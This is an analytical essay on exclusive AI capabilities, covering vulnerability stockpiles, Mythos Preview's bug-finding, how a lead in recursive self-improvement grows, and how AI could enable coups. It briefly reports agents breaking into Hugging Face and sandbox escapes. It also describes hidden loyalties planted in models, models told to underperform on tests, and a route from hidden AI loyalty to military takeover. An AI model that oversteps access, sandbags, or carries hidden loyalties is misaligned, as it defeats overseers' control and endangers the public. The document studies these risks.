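EternalBlue was an NSA exploit for a flaw in the part of Windows that shares files between computers. The agency had reportedly used it for more than five years. After learning it had been stolen, the NSA warned Microsoft, which released a patch on 14 March 2017. On 14 April a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the exploit. Four weeks later, hackers whom the US government identified as North Korean used it in WannaCry, a program that locked people's files and demanded a ransom. WannaCry spread to more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and forced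 British hospitals to cancel appointments. In June Russian military hackers used EternalBlue in the NotPetya attack, which cost $10 billion by the White House's estimate.

By RAND's estimate, others rediscover about one in seventeen of an agency's stockpiled flaws each year. A thief can steal the whole stockpile in a day and use it against the agency's own country. Two months before the WannaCry attack, Microsoft released a patch for the flaw that EternalBlue exploited, but hundreds of thousands of computers still lacked it when the attack began.

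### How fast a stock shrinks

If a stock loses flaws at a steady rate, the number left after t years is

S(t) = S<sub>0</sub> · e<sup>−dt</sup>

where S<sub>0</sub> is the number at the start and d is the yearly rate at which rediscovery and patching together remove flaws. Suppose an agency holds 100 flaws and stops looking for more. If d is 6 percent, it has 84 left after three years. If d is 60 percent, it has 17.

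In this formula, flaws last 1/d years on average, so RAND's average of 6.9 years implies a d of about 14.5 percent. That is more than twice the rediscovery rate, perhaps because flaws also disappear when makers rewrite their code for other reasons. With this d, the formula predicts that a quarter of the flaws would disappear within 2.0 years and a quarter would last more than 9.6 years. RAND's figures were 1.51 and 9.5 years, so the formula describes those flaws fairly well.

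| Yearly rate d | What it represents | Left after 1 year | Left after 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | RAND's rediscovery rate alone | 94% | 84% |
| 14.5% | RAND's average life of 6.9 years | 87% | 65% |
| 60% | Ten times as much searching by others | 55% | 17% |
| 100% | Brown's average life of one year | 37% | 5% |

AI could raise d by making everyone search more. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation*, a 2026 mathematical model, treats AI as a multiplier on the speed of discovery, so its equations imply that ten times the search effort finds the remaining flaws ten times as fast. Several members of Project Glasswing told Anthropic that they were finding bugs more than ten times faster with Mythos Preview. If everyone found bugs ten times faster, and the flaws in a secret stock were as easy to find as any others, RAND's 5.7 percent would become 57 percent.

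But the holder can also keep searching. The same mathematical model allows for programmers who keep writing new flaws, so that the supply never runs out. An agency that starts with no flaws and finds 100 a year has about 275 after three years if d is 6 percent and about 139 if d is 60 percent, so a tenfold increase in decay only halves its stock over that period. In the long run the stock levels off at the number found each year divided by d, which is about 1,700 flaws at the slow rate and 170 at the fast one. At 60 percent the agency depends much more on continued access to a good AI model.

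### What Mythos Preview found and what makers fixed

At the launch of Project Glasswing, Anthropic claimed that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. On 22 May it reported that the model had flagged 23,019 possible flaws in more than 1,000 open-source projects and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Security firms that Anthropic had engaged, and occasionally its own staff, checked 1,752 of those 6,202. They confirmed that 1,587 were real, but agreed with the high or critical rating for only 1,094. One confirmed flaw, in a cryptography library called wolfSSL that is used in billions of devices, would have let an attacker set up a convincing fake website for a bank.

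Anthropic (2026) published the latest count on 2 November, covering all its Claude models together. By then, the firms had confirmed 6,009 of the 6,376 flaws they had reviewed. The table compares this count with the May figures quoted in Coopersmith's (2026) post to a security mailing list, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*.

| Open-source flaws | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
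| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws patched | 6% | 12% |

Open-source maintainers cannot keep up with the reports of flaws, and in May some asked Anthropic to slow down. Companies that own their code patch it much faster. Mozilla fixed all 271 flaws that Mythos Preview found in Firefox 150, and users of Claude Security, a product that runs on a weaker public model, patched over 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks.

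Critics doubt the importance of these findings. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) denies that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do, and he objects that Anthropic withholds the details outsiders would need to check its claims. VulnCheck, a company that tracks vulnerabilities, credits Anthropic with 442 published flaws in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), about 0.5 percent of the year's total. Attackers had used only two of them. VulnCheck also reports that the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports. It counts only 217 fixes in Anthropic's public ledger, compared with 629 on its dashboard. The ledger probably lags, since VulnCheck found twice as many published flaws on its own.

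Anthropic's backlog amounts to a stockpile, though an unwanted one. Outside firms had confirmed 6,009 flaws by November, but Anthropic had passed on only 1,862 reports through that route. That left at most about 4,100 confirmed flaws waiting, since some were duplicates or already known to maintainers. Anyone who stole the list would have a collection like the one the NSA lost. The backlog will probably grow, because Mythos 5.2, released in November, is even better at finding flaws, according to Anthropic (Kovacs 2026, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*).

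### Whether other models find the same flaws

A secret stockpile stays useful for long only if other people's models miss the flaws that the holder's model finds. AISLE, a security company that has its own AI flaw-finder, tested this soon after the launch of Mythos. It gave small, cheap open-weight models only the relevant code for flaws that Anthropic had publicised. According to AISLE's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, all eight models recognised a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, an operating system common on servers. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, replies that only one of the eight fully worked out the test's other flaw, in the operating system OpenBSD. Giving the models only the relevant code also removed much of the difficulty of finding the flaws.

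David and Gervais (2026), in *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery*, gave models less help. They chose six flaws linked to Mythos and told each of three models which file to read, but not what was wrong with it. Across 54 attempts in total, GPT-5.5 found the intended flaw five times, a Claude Opus model found it once, and the open-weight Kimi K2 never did. The model identifiers in the paper suggest that the Claude and Kimi versions were about a year old, so the test probably understates what rivals could do. The researchers also allowed far less searching than Anthropic did.

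Better tools can make up for some of a model's weakness. *Code-Augur* (2026) describes an agent that used the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro to find, in 2.25 hours and for $1.39, a wolfSSL flaw first reported by Mythos. *Finding zero days with any model* (APNIC, 2026) describes how a researcher used public Claude models and the open-weight GLM 5.1 to repeat several of the publicised finds and discover new flaws. Repeated attempts also help. In *HoF-Bench*, Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues (2026) tested ten small models on 95 flaws that AISLE's own system had found, again telling them which files to read. The best model found 65 in four attempts, and together the ten found 84. Of the 11 flaws that every model missed when given extra background on the code, nine were in C, the language of much of the internet's basic software. The *HoF-Bench* researchers work for AISLE, which benefits if customers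 believe they don't need a frontier model.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) report the most realistic test in *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries*. Seven models searched 12 core Windows components without hints or access to the source code. An automated judge replayed every reported crash on a fresh machine and merged reports of the same flaw. The three open-weight models found 13 to 19 flaws each, and the four closed ones found 25 to 116.

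Kim and colleagues also measured how often the models agreed. In the model comparison, the models reported 110 findings of previously unknown flaws. These covered 70 different flaws, so at least 30 flaws turned up in only one model's results. For 77 of the findings, another model had already looked at the same piece of code and never reported a flaw there.

The study also allows a rough estimate of how fast such flaws disappear. Across all its experiments, the models found more than 200 flaws in an older version of Windows, of which 146 still caused a crash in a version released nine months later. At least a quarter had therefore stopped causing a crash, which corresponds to a yearly d of about 40 percent, between RAND's figure and the fast case in the table. The true rate may be lower, because some of the missing flaws may have survived in a form that the original test no longer triggered.

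### One strong model or several similar ones

These results support the idea that a single holder could build a lasting stockpile. If a model finds five times as many flaws as its rivals do, nobody else will be able to reproduce many of its discoveries. The holder can also choose targets whose defenders lack a comparable model. Anthropic bars companies in China and Russia from all its models, so an American agency using Mythos against their products would face weaker defenders. Mosk estimates that access to Mythos Preview more than doubled the number of flaws that Glasswing members disclosed relative to Chinese and Russian technology firms.

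The advantage is smaller if outsiders start searching neglected software. Mosk found that independent researchers who had previously worked only on members' products reported 57 percent fewer flaws in those products after the launch and about two and a half times as many elsewhere. Open-weight models also come close to a closed model's hacking ability within months. A stock can therefore start to decay quickly even if the holder had it to itself at first. The agency would then do best to use the flaws it holds early, which brings forward any damage and makes detection more likely.

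When several defenders have similar models, they can find and fix the flaws an attacker has stockpiled without knowing which ones those are. Different groups have already found the same flaws. VulnCheck found several that someone had apparently patched before Anthropic reported them, and AISLE had supplied a fix for one flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL well before Anthropic's report. Anthropic's ledger lists about 1,650 entries as "duplicate". Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a repeat of one of Anthropic's own findings, so VulnCheck is probably wrong to treat these entries as a sign that others are finding the flaws first.

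Mosk offers the best evidence so far on whether attackers are losing out. Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4 percent of the Glasswing members' disclosed flaws within a month. After the launch, that share fell by 0.9 percentage points relative to Chinese firms. The probability that attackers were already using a flaw when it became public fell by about 70 percent. Mosk reads this as a sign that defenders were finding flaws before attackers did. But the number of exploited flaws did not change, and it should have fallen if Mythos had been depleting attackers' stocks, unless attackers replaced what they lost. The shares could have dropped because members disclosed many extra flaws that no attacker had wanted. Mosk's data also end too soon to show an effect on flaws that attackers are saving for later.

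A stockpile of vulnerabilities does not shrink just because another spy agency finds the same flaws. If China finds a flaw that the NSA is keeping secret, both can go on using it, and each leaves its own country's computers open to the other. The NSA loses only its exclusive access, and may not know it. Stockpiles shrink when someone reports a flaw and the software's maker fixes it. The world could therefore be much less safe if only three spy agencies have strong models than if software makers have them too.

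### How attack and defence scale

*How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), by Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, argues that in some conflicts, increased investment by both sides first helps attackers and later helps defenders. For example, if two small armies on a long border both double in size, the invader gains because it has more troops to send through gaps that the defender still cannot cover. Once the defender has enough troops to hold the whole border, further growth on both sides makes invasion harder.

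Software can follow the same pattern. In a simplified version of their argument, a program contains N flaws, attackers find a share a of them, and defenders find and fix a share b. If the two sides search independently, the number of flaws left for attackers to use is

N · a · (1 − b)

Suppose some software has 1,000 flaws, and attackers and defenders are equally good at finding them. When each side finds 10 percent, attackers have 90 usable flaws, because defenders have missed 90 of the 100 that attackers found. Attackers have 250 usable flaws when each side finds 50 percent, 90 when each finds 90 percent, and about 10 when each finds 99 percent. Better models for everyone would therefore make software less secure at first and much more secure later. Nobody knows which stage most software has reached. The tests in Windows suggest that it is still early, since one model kept finding new flaws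 until its budget ran out.

An exclusive model makes the early stage worse. If attackers find 50 percent of 1,000 flaws and defenders find and fix only 5 percent, attackers can still use 475. If three defenders each find and fix half of the flaws independently, 63 remain. The real number would be higher, because a flaw that is hard for one model to find is often hard for the others. Even a few flaws could be enough for a break-in. *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea*, an older paper on whether searching for flaws makes software safer, cites earlier work showing that a defender must work much harder than a dedicated attacker to prevent a single break-in.

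Defenders also benefit only from the flaws they fix. Suppose both sides find 90 percent of 1,000 flaws, but makers and users repair only a third of what the defenders find. Then b is 30 percent, and attackers have 630 usable flaws, compared with 90 if every flaw the defenders found were repaired. By November, maintainers had patched 12 percent of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them. For much open-source software, then, quicker repairs would protect users more than a better model for finding flaws.

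## When the withheld capability is AI research itself

The developer of a model that can do AI research can use it to build a better model, and so extend its lead. A secret trading method or a stock of software flaws, by contrast, does little to help its owner find the next one. The use of AI systems to improve AI systems is usually called recursive self-improvement, though writers disagree about how much of the work AI must do before the term applies.

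This capability also needs only one adopter, the developer itself. Even the developer takes time to adopt it, though far less than the forty years factories took to adopt electric motors. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's median researcher, ranked by use of AI agents, used them only modestly in January. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 worth a day at customer prices.

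A developer that sells a model capable of AI research also sells it to its rivals' researchers. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it limited the help the model would give with building frontier language models. According to Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, the company wanted to avoid "accelerating the actors most willing to violate" its ban on using Claude to develop competitors. At first, Anthropic would alter prompts or adjust the model itself to make its answers less useful, without telling users. The limits drew a backlash from AI researchers and developers (Fortune, 2026). A day after the release, Anthropic switched to openly passing such requests to the older Opus 4.8, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*.

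The blogger at Interconnects objected that the few users affected include researchers outside the big companies who study how these models work, and that safety depends on these researchers. The limits also made the capability harder to measure, because outside researchers could not test Anthropic's strongest public model on AI research.

### How a lead can grow

Suppose two developers are working towards the same series of models, and one is four months ahead. If the leader progresses s times as fast as the follower, then each month

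new lead = old lead + (s − 1) − leakage

where the lead is in months of the follower's progress, and leakage is whatever the follower gains that month from the leader's papers, former staff, model outputs or stolen files. At s = 1.5 and with no leakage, the lead grows by half a month every month and reaches ten months after a year. At s = 2 it reaches sixteen.

Leakage changes this a great deal. The last column of the table shows the result if a tenth of the lead leaks away each month, a rate chosen only for illustration.

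| Leader's relative speed (s) | Lead after a year, no leakage | Lead after a year, a tenth leaking monthly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 months | 1.1 months |
| 1.4 | 8.8 months | 4 months |
| 1.5 | 10 months | 4.7 months |
| 2 | 16 months | 8.3 months |

With this much leakage, a leader has to work 1.4 times as fast as its follower just to stay four months ahead. So the gap between two developers can stay steady even if one would be much faster than the other working alone.

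In the table, s stays the same all year. The lead reinforces itself only if a longer lead makes the leader faster. Suppose each month of lead adds 12.5 percent to the leader's relative speed, so that s is 1.5 at four months and 2 at eight. Without leakage, the lead passes sixteen months within a year and its growth keeps accelerating. If a tenth of the lead leaks away each month, it reaches only 5.4 months by the end of the year. If an eighth leaks away, the lead doesn't grow at all.

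The speed s is the leader's research pace divided by the follower's, and both developers use AI in their research. If the leader's agents double its pace and the follower's slightly older agents raise its pace by 80 percent, s is only 1.11, and a four-month lead grows to 5.3 months in a year. Reports that AI is speeding up research at one company are weak evidence about its lead unless its rivals are getting less out of their own models.

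A lead that stays the same length in time can become more valuable as progress speeds up. If some ability doubles every six months, a developer that is six months ahead is twice as capable as its rival. If the ability starts doubling every two months, the same six-month lead eventually makes the developer eight times as capable. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) warn in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that a rapid acceleration could turn small differences in technical skill among companies and states into large differences in power.

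### Diminishing returns, computing power and pauses

The leader has to discover things, while the follower can often work towards results it knows are possible. Discovery also tends to get harder. Cunningham and colleagues cite research finding that steady improvement in industries from agriculture to semiconductors took more and more research effort. If AI research is similar, s will fall as the leader uses up the easier ideas.

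AI may also help with only some parts of the work. Suppose training a model involves two steps that cost $10 million each. If agents make one step ten times cheaper, the total falls from $20 million to $11 million. Making that step free would save only another $1 million, so further progress depends on the other step. Cunningham and colleagues expect this to produce "growth spurts", in which AI research accelerates for a while and then slows. They think agents will help most with tasks whose results a computer can check easily, such as making a model run faster, and less with designing new kinds of model.

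Testing research ideas also takes computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only 10 percent of its research computing in 2024 for final training runs and the rest for experiments and other runs. If a developer's agents propose ten times as many ideas but its chips can test only twice as many, most of the ideas will go untested. Nobody has a good measure of how far extra research labour can replace extra chips, and the best-known attempt, by Whitfill and Wu, was inconclusive. Some new algorithms also help mainly at a very large scale, so a leader may not benefit from an idea until it has more chips. A follower with fewer ideas but more chips could close part of the gap.

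Withholding the AI model makes the shortage of chips worse. In a version of their model that includes money, Cunningham and colleagues add a second feedback loop, in which better AI models bring in revenue that buys more chips and data. A developer that keeps its best AI model to itself weakens this loop, unless investors make up the lost income.

The leader may also have to stop some of its own work, as OpenAI did in July after discovering that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. It temporarily shut down part of its training system and stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it was preparing to release. Its computing use for reinforcement learning fell sharply. New restrictions on Astra in August had a smaller overall effect. Computing use for Astra-class reinforcement learning fell by a further 59 percent in a week, but researchers moved to other models, which offset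 about 85 percent of that drop.

Developers are reluctant to slow down alone. In June, Anthropic called for a way to slow frontier development worldwide, arguing that a pause by one company would only change who leads, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* adds that the company did not want to let the "least cautious" catch up. A developer that believes its lead is growing has an even stronger reason not to pause.

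### What Anthropic and OpenAI report

Anthropic published the most detailed figures in September 2026, in the Anthropic R&D Automation Index. It rates research tasks from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works without any person involved. At AL4 Claude "leads", meaning it does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, reports that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. For more than 90 percent of the work, Claude either led or did large parts under close direction. Claude had not reached AL5 in any area Anthropic measured. About 30,000 agents were working at any given time on the company's most-used internal platform.

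Anthropic designed this index and applied it to its own records, including Slack messages, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Outsiders may be able to check such figures later. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reports that the company plans to give evaluators from several organisations access comparable to its employees'. The larger problem is that the index measures who does the work, not how fast it goes. Claude could lead a quarter of all tasks and save little time if those tasks weren't holding up the research.

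Anthropic gave a much more modest estimate of its own speed in its August 2026 Risk Report, summarised in Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). It wrote that AI made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the research was going twice as fast as it would without AI. Claude led 26 percent of the work that month, and four months earlier staff had credited Mythos Preview with a fourfold gain in productivity.

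Research can speed up much less than coding does. Anthropic reports that the lines of code each engineer adds per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. If writing code once took half of all research time and now goes eight times as fast, research as a whole goes only about 1.8 times as fast. Even instant coding would only double its speed. This limit has appeared in practice at Anthropic, where human review of Claude's code has become the bottleneck, according to The Next Web.

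Surveys of staff are also a weak basis for such estimates. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, reviewed Anthropic's February risk report. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* cites earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. METR also criticises Anthropic for overlooking that AI research could speed up substantially before AI does all of it. This matters for the size of a lead because s can rise long before Claude reaches AL5.

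OpenAI announced on 6 September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In mid-August its research organisation used 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour. Agent effort had first exceeded human labour only in June. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* interprets the figure as a measure of how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not of how many researchers they could replace.

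OpenAI's other numbers support that reading. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours still needed at least one human intervention, and high-level planning made up a tiny part of what the agents did. Each researcher ran more experiments than ever before, but OpenAI notes that its supply of chips had also grown a lot, so the increase can't be credited to agents alone. The company expects overall progress to lag behind these measures because the tasks agents do worst will take up a growing share of researchers' time.

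### An outside test

The best independent evidence comes from *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). Its research questions came from two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not made public. One question was about the personalities that language models can take on, and the other was about how to detect when the data given to a certain type of model has changed. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and rented chips to answer each question and write a paper. The original authors then graded the agent's papers as conference reviewers would.

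Both papers failed, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents did all the engineering, including debugging rented machines and running hundreds of experiments, which most of the coauthors surveyed beforehand had not expected. Their first ideas resembled the authors' own. But each agent dropped its most ambitious idea within ten hours, after testing it on small or artificial data, and then wrote up a negative result. An AI reviewer rejected every draft over about fifteen rounds of revision. The agents responded mostly by adding caveats, and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

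Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own software and saw nearly all the same failures. This agent spent its whole budget in just over two days, though it did find real-world data to work with.

The sample is only two papers, and the reviewers knew an AI had written them. The team includes Narayanan and Kapoor, who disclose that they already considered runaway self-improvement unlikely. The team released most of the material so that others could check its interpretation. Newer models may do better, and Anthropic's limits on Fable 5 kept the team from testing the strongest model available at the time.

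The result's relevance to frontier companies depends on how they make progress. Agents have beaten skilled people at tasks with a clear score, such as speeding up the training of a small language model. If most progress comes from many small improvements of this kind, a developer could speed up a great deal even with agents that cannot write a good paper. Kirgis and colleagues say they do not know how much of frontier development depends on open-ended research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* similarly reports that Claude can match or outperform skilled people at running a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps remain in choosing goals. The gaps may be closing. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison in which Mythos Preview's research decisions beat those of human researchers 64 percent of the time, against 50 percent for Claude models released in 2025.

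### Whether the feedback sustains itself

Cunningham and colleagues ask when AI progress would keep accelerating even if the number of researchers and chips stopped growing. In their basic model, better algorithms produce more capable AI, and more capable AI helps find better algorithms. The loop accelerates by itself only if each round produces a larger improvement than the last.

They estimate its strength from three quantities. The efficiency of training algorithms has roughly tripled each year, and so has research effort, which suggests that research effort must double each time efficiency doubles to keep progress at the same pace. A doubling of efficiency also adds about 4.5 points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. AI would therefore have to double research effort with every 4.5 points, or raise it by roughly 15 percent per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above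 Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would reach the threshold if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made its research 15 percent more productive.

Nobody has measured this gain directly. As a rough guide, Cunningham and colleagues spread the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8, which gives about 9 percent per point, too little to sustain an acceleration. They consider the fourfold figure an overestimate. If Anthropic's research goes less than twice as fast, as the company believed in August, the gain by the same calculation is at most about 4 percent per point.

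The threshold is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate, in which the efficiency of the whole model-building process improves tenfold a year. If research effort has still only tripled, the threshold falls to about 7 percent, below their 9 percent figure. But research effort has probably grown faster lately, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research computing used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. In the summer of 2026, the feedback was probably too weak to sustain itself, but it was getting stronger.

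An acceleration might also be confined to tasks that a computer can check, such as software and mathematics, and leave a company no better at running a hospital or designing a drug. That would be a disappointment for the economy, but it could be enough in a contest for power, since finding software flaws is one of those tasks.

A lead can grow even if the feedback from AI models to AI research never becomes self-sustaining. The leader only has to gain more from its own models than its rivals gain from theirs, after accounting for what leaks to them.

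### From better software to a larger economy

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a 2025 report by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson published by the research organisation Forethought, makes the best-known case that software improvements alone could accelerate AI progress. Once AI systems can do the work of AI researchers, a more efficient algorithm lets the same data centre run more of them, and they look for further improvements. The developer needs no new chips, which take years to order and install. If the first doubling of efficiency took a year and each later one took 20 percent less time than the one before, five doublings would take about 40 months instead of 60.

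This would matter for a lead because the gap would widen before rivals could respond by buying more hardware, as they usually do. But the record of past software progress doesn't show it accelerating by itself, and Cunningham and colleagues count Eth and Davidson's own estimates among the evidence for this. The argument depends on what happens after AI takes over the research, when the shortage of chips for experiments could hold progress back much more than it does now. Data could hold it back too, since Beren Millidge, whom Cunningham and colleagues cite, argues that most progress in algorithms is really progress in the data that companies train on.

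In August 2025, METR asked experts and forecasters with strong records how likely it was that the growth rate of the effective computing power behind AI would triple by 2029. The experts' median answer was 20 percent, and the forecasters' was 8 percent. Some people in the industry expect faster progress. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in May 2026 that there was a 60 percent chance that an AI system able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028.

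Davidson has also argued that one country could outgrow the rest of the world. In an economy that grows by 3 percent a year, a country one year behind the leader produces about 3 percent less. If AI and robots could do nearly all work, including building more AI and robots, growth might speed up as the economy got larger. Once output doubled every year, a country one year behind would produce half as much as the leader, and the gap would keep widening. The leader could pull ahead without attacking other countries or holding them back, though it might be tempted to use a much shorter lead to seize control.

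This argument holds only if the leading country can turn a long lead in software into a lead in output. To do that, it would have to build power stations, mines and factories at great speed, and local opposition has already slowed data centre construction. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report in The Economist that companies cancelled at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026 because of it. No country makes everything that advanced chips require, so others could charge more for what they supply or refuse to sell it. They could also copy the leader's technology, as Germany and the United States did with Britain's. AI's effect on ordinary business is also still small. In a 2026 survey of over 5,000 executives, nine in ten said that AI had not changed their firm's productivity or employment in the past three years.

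### Signs that a lead is growing

The most direct sign would be a longer gap between developers, measured from when each first used its model internally rather than from its release. If the theory of a growing lead is right, the gap should widen over several generations of models, not just once, and rival companies should no longer match one another within weeks.

Cunningham and colleagues list data that companies could publish without giving away their methods. The table adds what each would have to show.

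| Measurement | Sign of a growing lead | Public evidence in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Lag from first internal use | Longer with each generation of models | Mostly release dates |
| Growth in algorithmic efficiency at each company | Faster at the leader than at its rivals | Uncertain estimates for models since 2024 |
| Research gained from each new model | About 15 percent or more per index point, which would also make the feedback self-sustaining | Staff surveys |
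| Spending on people, experiments and running agents | Agents replace researchers without progress stalling for lack of chips | Partial estimates, and none for running agents |
| Share of technical advances produced by AI | Higher at the leader than at its rivals | Each company's own measures of work done by AI |

The extra research progress from each new model is the hardest to measure well. A company could randomly give some teams the newest model and others the previous one, then compare their progress. Randomly varying each team's staff and chips would show whether people or chips are holding back research, but it would be expensive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheaper substitute, which is to ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the chips, or both. Repeating Kirgis and colleagues' test with stronger models would show whether agents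 are learning to choose good questions, which neither developer's usage figures can show.

OpenAI thinks the law should require companies to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement. A single company's figures would show whether its own research was accelerating, but an evaluator would also need the same figures from its closest rival to calculate s.

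## How exclusive access could let a small group take power

A lead in trading or hacking can make its holder richer or better informed, but governing a country requires many people to cooperate. Soldiers have to follow orders, officials have to carry out policies, and workers have to keep the economy running. Any of them can refuse, which limits what even a dictator can do. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought, that AI could remove this limit by doing the work of the people who might refuse.

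In the August 2025 AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson describes two ways people seize power illegally. In a military coup, officers use troops to replace the government. In an executive coup, a head of state removes the limits on their own power, for example by filling the courts with loyalists. Military coups almost never happen in established democracies. Executive coups are rare too, but Venezuela, a democracy for decades, had become authoritarian by 2020.

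Coup plotters have sometimes needed only a few battalions. Naunihal Singh argues in *Seizing Power*, a book Davidson draws on, that soldiers mainly want to avoid fighting each other and to end up on the winning side. Plotters therefore capture radio stations and important buildings to convince the rest of the army that they have already won. But they still need those few battalions, and afterwards they need a functioning country. In Ghana, military rulers eventually gave way to a more democratic government because so much of society was dissatisfied with them.

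### Three risk factors

Davidson and his coauthors focus on AI systems that outperform the best human experts at designing weapons, hacking, planning and persuasion, and that can control robots as capable as soldiers. Nobody has built such systems, but a company that did could run many copies. Davidson and his coauthors cite a forecast that the largest AI company will have computers capable of about 10<sup>23</sup> operations a second by 2030. Estimates for the human brain range from 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup>. If AI used computing power as efficiently as a brain, the company could run between a million and 10 billion copies.

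The report names three risk factors. Singular loyalty means AI systems in the army or government openly obey one person. Secret loyalty means they appear to serve an institution while working for someone else. Exclusive access means a few people can use AI far more capable than anyone else's, which makes the other two easier to achieve. A president could ask the best available model how to get obedient systems into the army, and a company's chief executive could use that model to hide a loyalty in AI systems that outsiders' weaker tools would miss.

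*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* notes that AI can change who holds power even when it behaves exactly as its operators intend.

### How access could narrow to a few people

Davidson and colleagues expect the number of frontier developers to shrink. The cost of building a frontier model has been growing about 2.5 times a year, and a developer that automates AI research might gain a long lead over the rest. Governments might also merge the companies into one project to keep the technology from terrorists and rival states. A US congressional commission has called for an AI version of the Manhattan Project. A developer with a long lead could protect it by buying up chips, lobbying for restrictions on competitors or sabotaging their training runs.

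The number had not shrunk by the end of 2026, and rivals were still catching up with one another within weeks or months. The report lists reasons for this. Matching a given level of ability gets cheaper every year, thieves may steal models, and growing profits attract new developers. The report judged these forces weaker than the ones pushing towards concentration, which has been wrong so far.

Access can also narrow inside a single company, even one with many competitors. In 2025 many employees of AI companies could use models with few safeguards. As models become more dangerous, companies will probably restrict their staff's access, but a chief executive could demand an exemption by citing productivity or legal liability, and a head of state could cite national security. Senior people also decide who gets computing power. The score of OpenAI's o1 model on a mathematics contest rose from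 about 20 percent to about 80 percent when it could compute for longer, so two people with the same model can have very different capabilities.

Automating research would narrow access further, because the researchers who now need access to the model for their work would lose their jobs to it. The few people left could tell a model to do badly on tests so that outsiders would underestimate it. According to the report, no rule in April 2025 required companies to tell the public what their internal models could do.

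### A company leader's route

In the report, a company leader's route to power begins with the company's own research and ends with the army. At each step the leader still needs something from other people.

1. The chief executive gets the best model without safeguards or monitoring. Engineers have to grant this access, the board has to tolerate it, and customers or investors have to keep paying for chips.
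2. AI agents replace the company's researchers. The model has to be able to do the research alone, and the people who leave must not raise the alarm.
3. The executive tells the agents to build a hidden loyalty into the next model, which passes it on to its successors. Anyone who checks the code, the training data or the finished model has to miss it.
4. The army buys weapons that run on these models or that the models designed. Procurement officers have to choose the company, contractors have to build the hardware, and military testers have to find nothing wrong.
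5. The executive orders the weapons to seize control. The group no longer needs soldiers on its side, but it does need the rest of the armed forces to hold back.

The report also describes ways to skip the fourth step. A group with far better hacking tools than anyone else could take over autonomous weapons built by other companies, if the army already used enough of them. The group could also secretly build its own, which would require land, materials and factories that nobody inspected.

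A company could also gain lasting power without a coup. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that a leading company or country might use a temporary advantage to buy up rare minerals and sites for power stations before others saw their value, file enormous numbers of patents, or shape regulation in its favour. It would need sellers, patent offices and legislators to cooperate, but it might not have to break any law.

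### A head of state's route

A head of state has less need for secrecy. In Davidson's example, rising tension between the United States and China leads the American armed forces to deploy autonomous weapons in a hurry. The president insists that the weapons obey the commander-in-chief, as drones do today. At this stage the president needs Congress to pay for the weapons, companies to supply them, and officials to accept the chain of command.

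The president then begins to ignore court rulings and laws. When crowds protest, the drones disperse them, which human soldiers might have refused to do. AI systems replace officials who resist. The president depends on fewer and fewer people, and eventually needs only the companies and technicians that keep the machines running.

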